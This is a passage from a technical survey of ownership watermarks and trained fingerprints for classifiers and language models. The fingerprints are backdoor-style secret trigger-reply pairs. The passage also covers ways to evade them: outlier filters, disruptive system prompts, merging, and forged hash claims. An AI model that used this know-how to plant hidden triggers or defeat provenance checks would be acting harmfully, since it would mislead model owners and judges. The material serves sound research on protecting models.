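Fine-pruning offers another test, since in Jia and colleagues' experiment it removed the thief's watermark and left the owner's. But the owner's model had labelled the data, and the parties dispute whose model to trust, so a judge would have to repeat the procedure with each side's model labelling the data.

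### Hosts that refuse odd queries

Every test so far assumes that the suspect model returns outputs for the secret inputs. Liu and colleagues note that a judge needs only ordinary access to the service, and that the service's operator need not know about the test. But the secret inputs are usually outliers, which an operator can look for automatically.

Jia and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST. They imagined a thief who runs a detector on the activations of the last hidden layer and gives a random answer whenever an input looks unusual. One such detector, Local Outlier Factor, flags a point if its surroundings are much emptier than those of its neighbours. Another, Isolation Forest, splits the data at random and flags points that are separated from the rest after only a few splits.

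| Detector | Watermark inputs detected | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local Outlier Factor | 99.93% | 7.00 points |
| Isolation Forest | 92.82% | 8.64 points |

Either detector would undermine the ownership test. A copy that matches 58% of the secret inputs when it answers normally would match only about 13% with Isolation Forest, barely more than chance. The owner would then need roughly 200 queries for even an average result to reach statistical significance. With Local Outlier Factor, the match rate would be almost exactly 10%.

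Jia and colleagues argue that the detector would lose too much accuracy to be worthwhile for the thief. A loss of seven points means the detector also flags roughly one ordinary query in eleven, which customers would probably notice. But the thief can choose a less sensitive setting, or switch the detector on only for new customers. Entanglement didn't hide the stamped images from the detectors.

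Inputs that are further from the task should be easier for a host to detect. The noise images in *ChainMarks* look like television static, so a simple check on neighbouring pixels could probably reject them without affecting any photographs. The hash that protects the pairs against false claims also makes them conspicuous. *ChainMarks* reports that blurring, denoising, JPEG compression and reducing the number of pixel values failed to defeat its watermark or four older ones, but in those tests the host altered the queries and still answered them rather than rejecting them.

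If a suspect service has a filter that gives random answers to odd images, the owner can sometimes detect it by sending the same odd image several times, because an ordinary classifier would give the same answer each time. Finding such a filter is weak evidence of theft, because honest services also have reasons to reject strange inputs.

### Watermarks with a mathematical guarantee

Tests against known removal attacks can't rule out a better attack. A certified watermark comes with a proof that it survives every attack within a stated limit. Ngo and colleagues mention randomized smoothing, a common way to obtain such proofs, among the methods for strengthening watermarks.

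The idea is to add random noise of size σ to all the weights, many times over, and average the results. Suppose these noisy versions of the marked model match a share p of the pairs on average. If a thief moves the weights by a total distance d, the average for noisy versions of his model is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 95%, the average stays above 74% when d equals σ, and above 36% when d is twice σ. This holds for any method of changing the weights, including one that nobody has invented yet.

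In a network with a million weights, though, the noise alone moves them a total distance of about 1,000σ, far more than the guarantee covers. The owner also needs the suspect's weights to calculate the average. An extracted copy starts from new weights, usually far from the original's, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

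## Secret query-response pairs in language models

The owner of a language model can mark it in much the same way as a classifier. He chooses secret prompts, assigns each one a set reply, and fine-tunes the model to minimize

sum of −ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over the secret pairs,

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model answers prompt xᵢ with reply yᵢ. This is the same cross-entropy loss as before, with tokens in place of classes. If the reply has several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it.

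Many developers publish their models' weights under a licence. They usually worry that a company will fine-tune a model and sell access to it in breach of the licence.

### "Fingerprint" instead of "watermark"

Language-model papers usually call these pairs fingerprints. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain this choice by separating three problems. A "model watermark" shows whether a model wrote a given text. An "API watermark" shows whether someone trained a model on the answers of a paid service. A "fingerprint" shows whether someone made a suspect model by fine-tuning the owner's weights. Xu and colleagues object that an earlier paper used "watermark" for this last problem too.

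Secret query-response pairs in language models use the same construction that Adi and colleagues used for image classifiers. The new name, "fingerprint", doesn't cover copies that a thief trains on the model's answers. It does, however, cover intrinsic fingerprints, which an owner finds in a finished model, so "trained fingerprint" is a clearer term for a pair that the owner has trained into the model.

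### What counts as an outlier in text

As with images, a pair is an outlier if the prompt is rare or if the reply is unlikely for that prompt. Rare prompts include strings of random tokens and strings of under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in the model's training text. The owner can also pair a natural question with an answer that the model would rarely give.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, compared types of prompt by training Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,024 pairs with random one-token replies. Prompts made of random tokens lowered its benchmark scores least, natural English prompts lowered them more, and half-garbled prompts lowered them most. A nonsense prompt is unlike anything a user would type, so the model can memorise its reply without changing much else. But a host can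 filter out nonsense more easily than natural questions, which look like ordinary queries.

Choosing a reply for a natural question is difficult. If the reply is too likely, other models will give it by accident. If it is too unlikely, training has to change the model a lot, and this can disturb its answers to similar questions. For example, to reach the same final probability, training has to raise a reply's logit by about 9.5 more if the reply starts with a probability of one in a million than if it starts at 0.014.

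### The chance of a false match

Suppose an unmarked model gives each set reply with a probability of 0.01, and the owner sends ten independent prompts. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The chance of at least two is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 · 0.01 · 0.99⁹ = 0.43%,

and the chance of at least three is 0.011%. Two matches would therefore be good evidence against a single suspect.

Longer replies make accidental matches much rarer. If the owner draws five tokens at random from a list of 600, an unmarked model has at most about one chance in 80 trillion of producing exactly that sequence.

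As with a single target class, the matches may not be independent if all the prompts have the same reply. The calculation also assumes that the host samples each token according to its probability. If the host always picks the most likely token, a model will match a given pair either every time or never. The 0.01 must then be the probability that an unmarked model matches a randomly chosen pair.

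### Nonsense prompts

Xu and colleagues paired ten prompts with the same reply, the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each prompt was a random mixture of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". They added five ordinary instructions per pair to keep the model from producing nonsense on other prompts, for a total of 60 training examples. Marking a model with 13 billion parameters took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

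They marked 11 models and then fine-tuned them on common instruction datasets, as a user might, to produce 51 modified models. When they had marked the models by training all the weights on the pairs, ten of the 11 still gave the reply to 32% to 44% of the prompts on average after this fine-tuning, and the other gave it to 78%. With a BadNets-style backdoor, which used the rare token "cf" as its trigger, the rate fell to 0% in ten models and 6% in the other.

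Another version trains only the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) and a small add-on that the owner keeps private. It scored 100% on all 11 models. To test a suspect model, the owner puts its embeddings into the original published model and attaches the add-on. This leaves out most of the weights that the user's fine-tuning changed, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. The test also requires the suspect's weights, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only text.

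For black-box verification, Xu and colleagues improved the version that trains all the weights. They put the nonsense inside a request to decrypt a message and calculated the loss only on the reply, so the model no longer learned to predict the random prompts. In the new test, 11 of 12 fine-tuned models gave the reply to every secret prompt, and the twelfth gave it to 75% of them.

A model watermarked this way can learn to give the secret reply to any nonsense prompt that resembles the secret ones. After one round of fine-tuning, a 13-billion-parameter model gave the reply to 35.7% of similar nonsense prompts that weren't among the secret ones.

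In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by using under-trained tokens. A language model's last layer has a row of weights for each token. Training teaches the model not to predict tokens that never occur, so their rows become similar. Cai and colleagues averaged the rows of known unused tokens and picked the 2% of tokens whose rows were closest to this average. They joined 11 to 15 of these tokens into a prompt and five into a reply, then trained the model on this single pair for 30 passes.

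All four models, each with about seven billion parameters, learned the pair. Each marked model then received 500 random strings of similar length. The table shows how often these strings produced the secret reply, with results for Xu and colleagues' method and for a pair made of ordinary random tokens.

| Marked model | Xu and colleagues' method | Ordinary random tokens | Under-trained tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
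| Llama-2-7B-chat | 65.6% | 92.6% | 5.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83.4% | Pair not learned | 2.8% |
| AmberChat | 24.8% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0% | Pair not learned | 0% |

These rates show how easily someone who holds a copy of a marked model could discover the secret reply. The test may understate how easy this is, because Cai and colleagues drew the strings from the whole vocabulary. Someone who knew the method would try under-trained tokens first, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge makes the search easier. The rates don't measure the risk of accusing an honest developer, because they come from marked models.

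The pair survived in Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, the largest with about 200,000 examples. This is plausible because ordinary text rarely contains the tokens. But with only one pair, the owner has no other evidence if further training removes it.

### Replies chosen by a hash

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use ten secret questions and a list of 256 short replies such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". The questions are either strings of ten random tokens or natural-language questions on unusual subjects. They choose the reply to each question by hashing that question together with all ten questions and the whole list of replies, so changing one word in one question reassigns all ten replies.

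Unlike a classifier's host, a language model's host can add standing instructions, known as a system prompt, to every query. If the instructions tell the model to talk like a pirate, the model may never give the set reply. Russinovich and colleagues therefore train the model on each pair under many different system prompts, and add random tokens before and after the question. Another part of the loss penalizes changes to the model's answers to other questions, including questions on the same subjects.

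Across four marked models with up to 13 billion parameters, the average probability of the preset replies was between 93.8% and 100%. With seven system prompts designed to disrupt the test, the probability stayed above 99% for random questions and averaged 82.8% for natural ones.

Other fingerprints did much worse in the same test. The probability of Xu and colleagues' reply fell below 4% when the system prompt only asked for courteous answers. The success rate of Nasery and colleagues' pairs fell from 100% to below 10% under instructions about style. Training the model on those pairs in its chat format raised the rate to about 90%, but the model then followed system prompts less reliably. Russinovich and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and they had designed their own method to avoid this weakness.

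The test of further fine-tuning measured how many trials an owner would need for a 99% chance of at least two correct replies. A trial presumably covers all ten questions, since one question can't produce two correct replies. The ranges cover tests with and without the disruptive system prompts.

| Model and further training | Trials, random questions | Trials, natural questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
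| Llama-3-8B, general instructions | 1–2 | 1–270 |
| Llama-3-8B, general instructions and then medical chats | 2–6 | 3–35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, medical chats | 1–25 | 1–2 |

Random questions survived fine-tuning better than natural ones in the base model, but natural questions did better in the Instruct model. Russinovich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that random questions survive better. In the base model's tests, the owner could also adjust the prompt format to suit the suspect model.

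An owner can claim a model after two correct replies out of ten. Based on their measurements, Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unmarked model gives each correct reply with a probability of at most 0.001, so the chance of a false match is about 1 in 22,000.

The low threshold, however, weakens the protection against forged claims. The paper calculates a chance of at most (1/256)¹⁰ that someone guesses all ten replies correctly, but a cheat needs only two. He could record a model's answers to ten questions, include them in his own list of 256 replies, and reorder the list until the hash assigns two of them to the right questions. About one order in 1,500 would work, so a computer would find one almost immediately. A judge should therefore ask for a dated commitment to the questions and the list, as with image classifiers.

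### Replies that are unlikely but not bizarre

Nasery and colleagues look for replies that other models would rarely give but that wouldn't disturb the marked model much. A language model writes a natural prompt of 16 tokens, and they rank the possible next tokens by the original model's probabilities. They exclude the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and choose the reply at random from the next three.

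Suppose the prompt is "The best place to read on a rainy day is the". If "library", "sofa" and "bed" make up the top 80% of the original model's probability, the reply might be "attic", which is unusual but sensible. The method guarantees that the original model gives the chosen reply less than 20% of the time, and the average in experiments was 1.4%.

Two measures limit the damage from training a model on secret query-response pairs. After each training step, the weights are moved three quarters of the way back to the original model's, and text generated by the original model is mixed into the training data. Trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B learned 24,576 pairs, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, with little loss on standard benchmarks. More of these pairs survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, than pairs with random replies.

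An owner might need thousands of pairs because each test can reveal the pair it uses, which hosts can then filter out. The owner may also want to give each customer a differently marked copy to trace leaks. Customers could compare their copies to find the differences, so some pairs must appear in several copies. In Russinovich and colleagues' design, N copies need at least N(N − 1) pairs in total, which is 9,900 for 100 customers.

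A large set also makes up for a weak guarantee about false matches. Because the owner picks each reply at random from three candidates, Nasery and colleagues can guarantee only that an unmarked model matches with a probability of at most one in three. With ten pairs at that rate, seven or more would match 2% of the time. With M pairs and k candidates, they show that the chance of more than m matches is at most

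exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/k)²), for m above M/k.

For 1,000 pairs and three candidates, the chance that an unrelated model matches more than 400 pairs is below 0.02%. The owner could then prove his claim even if fine-tuning had erased more than half of the pairs. This guarantee holds only if the owner chose among the candidates independently and at random, and nobody else knows the choices. Other models' actual match rates should usually be lower, but the owner should still measure these rates because another model might also prefer plausible replies like "attic".

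### How many examples the model needs

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, tested how much training such a response requires. They used backdoors for four purposes, including making a model identify its developer. Each trigger was a special string in the system prompt. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without it. All four models gave the identifying reply in every test with the trigger and in none without it.

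Li and colleagues repeated the training with 10, 50, 100 and 200 trigger examples, each time with an equal number of ordinary ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B responded to the trigger almost perfectly even with 10 trigger examples, while Gemma-2-9B needed more for some purposes. They put the necessary number at "10-20", although they didn't test 20.

These examples all teach one rule about one trigger, so ten examples aren't equivalent to ten independent secret pairs. The models needed far fewer examples than the 250 malicious documents in the earlier poisoning experiments, which is unsurprising because half of the fine-tuning data contained the trigger.

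The response often survived further training on general instructions, but training on code weakened it in some models. The system prompt is also an awkward place for an ownership test, because the company running a stolen copy controls that prompt and the owner may be able to type only into the user's part of the query.

### Generating the weight change from a description

An owner who wants a different pair for each customer normally has to fine-tune the model again each time. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a second network, the generator, which takes a description such as "if you receive this message, output this text" and produces the weight changes that put the pair into the model.

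For a layer with weight matrix W, the generator outputs two thin matrices, A and B, and adds a multiple of their product BA to W. This compact form of weight change, known as LoRA, avoids generating a new value for every weight. With 4,096 inputs and outputs and the rank of 8 that Chen and colleagues use, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, while W contains almost 17 million.

They trained generators for 15 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,988 descriptions. The language model's weights stayed fixed while its errors on the pairs guided the generator's training. Training took 25 to 120 hours per model on one graphics processor. The generator then needed only a single pass for each new description. On 300 unseen descriptions, 96% to 100% of the pairs passed the test for success.

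That test is fairly lenient. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to the secret prompt and 100 to a plain request for the fingerprint message. A pair passed if the two groups differed significantly in their average similarity to the set reply. With 100 replies in each group, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations is enough, so a pair can pass even if the model rarely gives the exact reply. An unmarked model could also pass if the two prompts led it to write different kinds of text.

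Most models scored higher on average across three benchmarks with the added weights, but the weights lowered the scores of 14 of the 15 models on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, by up to 5.5 points.

The generator calculates the new weights from a description that contains both the secret prompt and the reply, using a calculation it learned from other pairs. Neither the generator nor the language model trains on the new pair, so the method is closer to direct editing than to training. The model's weights still come to depend on the pair, so the earlier argument still applies.

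### Compression, merging and deliberate opponents

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, which reduces the memory it needs but changes the weights slightly. Russinovich and colleagues found that storing weights as eight-bit integers usually lowered the probability of the set replies by less than 0.5%, and never by more than 2.5%. Chen and colleagues' generated fingerprints had success rates between 94.3% and 100% at eight bits. Small rounding errors are unlikely to change a reply whose probability is close to 1. Using fewer than eight bits could do more damage.

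Merging combines the weights of several models derived from the same base, often by averaging them. If marking changed the weights by Δ, averaging the marked model equally with an unmarked one keeps only Δ/2 and adds half of the other model's changes. The merged model still gives the secret reply if that reply remains sufficiently more likely than the alternatives. Nasery and colleagues cite merging as a known attack on fingerprints. Chain & Hash, Backdoor4Good and Prompt2Fingerprint don't test it, and their fine-tuning results are weak evidence about merging because fine-tuning on ordinary text doesn't systematically shrink Δ.

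Research in 2025 found that a fingerprint's survival under ordinary changes doesn't imply that it will survive a deliberate opponent.

### New models trained on the marked model's answers

These methods all aim to recognise the owner's weights after someone has modified them. Detecting a thief who trains a new model on the marked model's answers is a different problem, which Xu and colleagues assign to API watermarks. As with image classifiers, the thief's queries almost certainly don't include the secret ones.

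Russinovich and colleagues' training makes indirect transfer even less likely because it penalizes changes to the ordinary answers a thief would collect. Thousands of natural pairs might leave more of a trace in those answers, but this would need a direct test.

The closest evidence comes from the subliminal learning experiments described earlier. One backdoor partly carried over when the students shared the teacher's base model and learned from its probabilities, but another didn't. Neither experiment used a trained fingerprint, and a thief may start from a different base model or see only the model's text output. An owner who wants to detect such copies needs a mark that affects ordinary answers, such as an API watermark or an entangled watermark.
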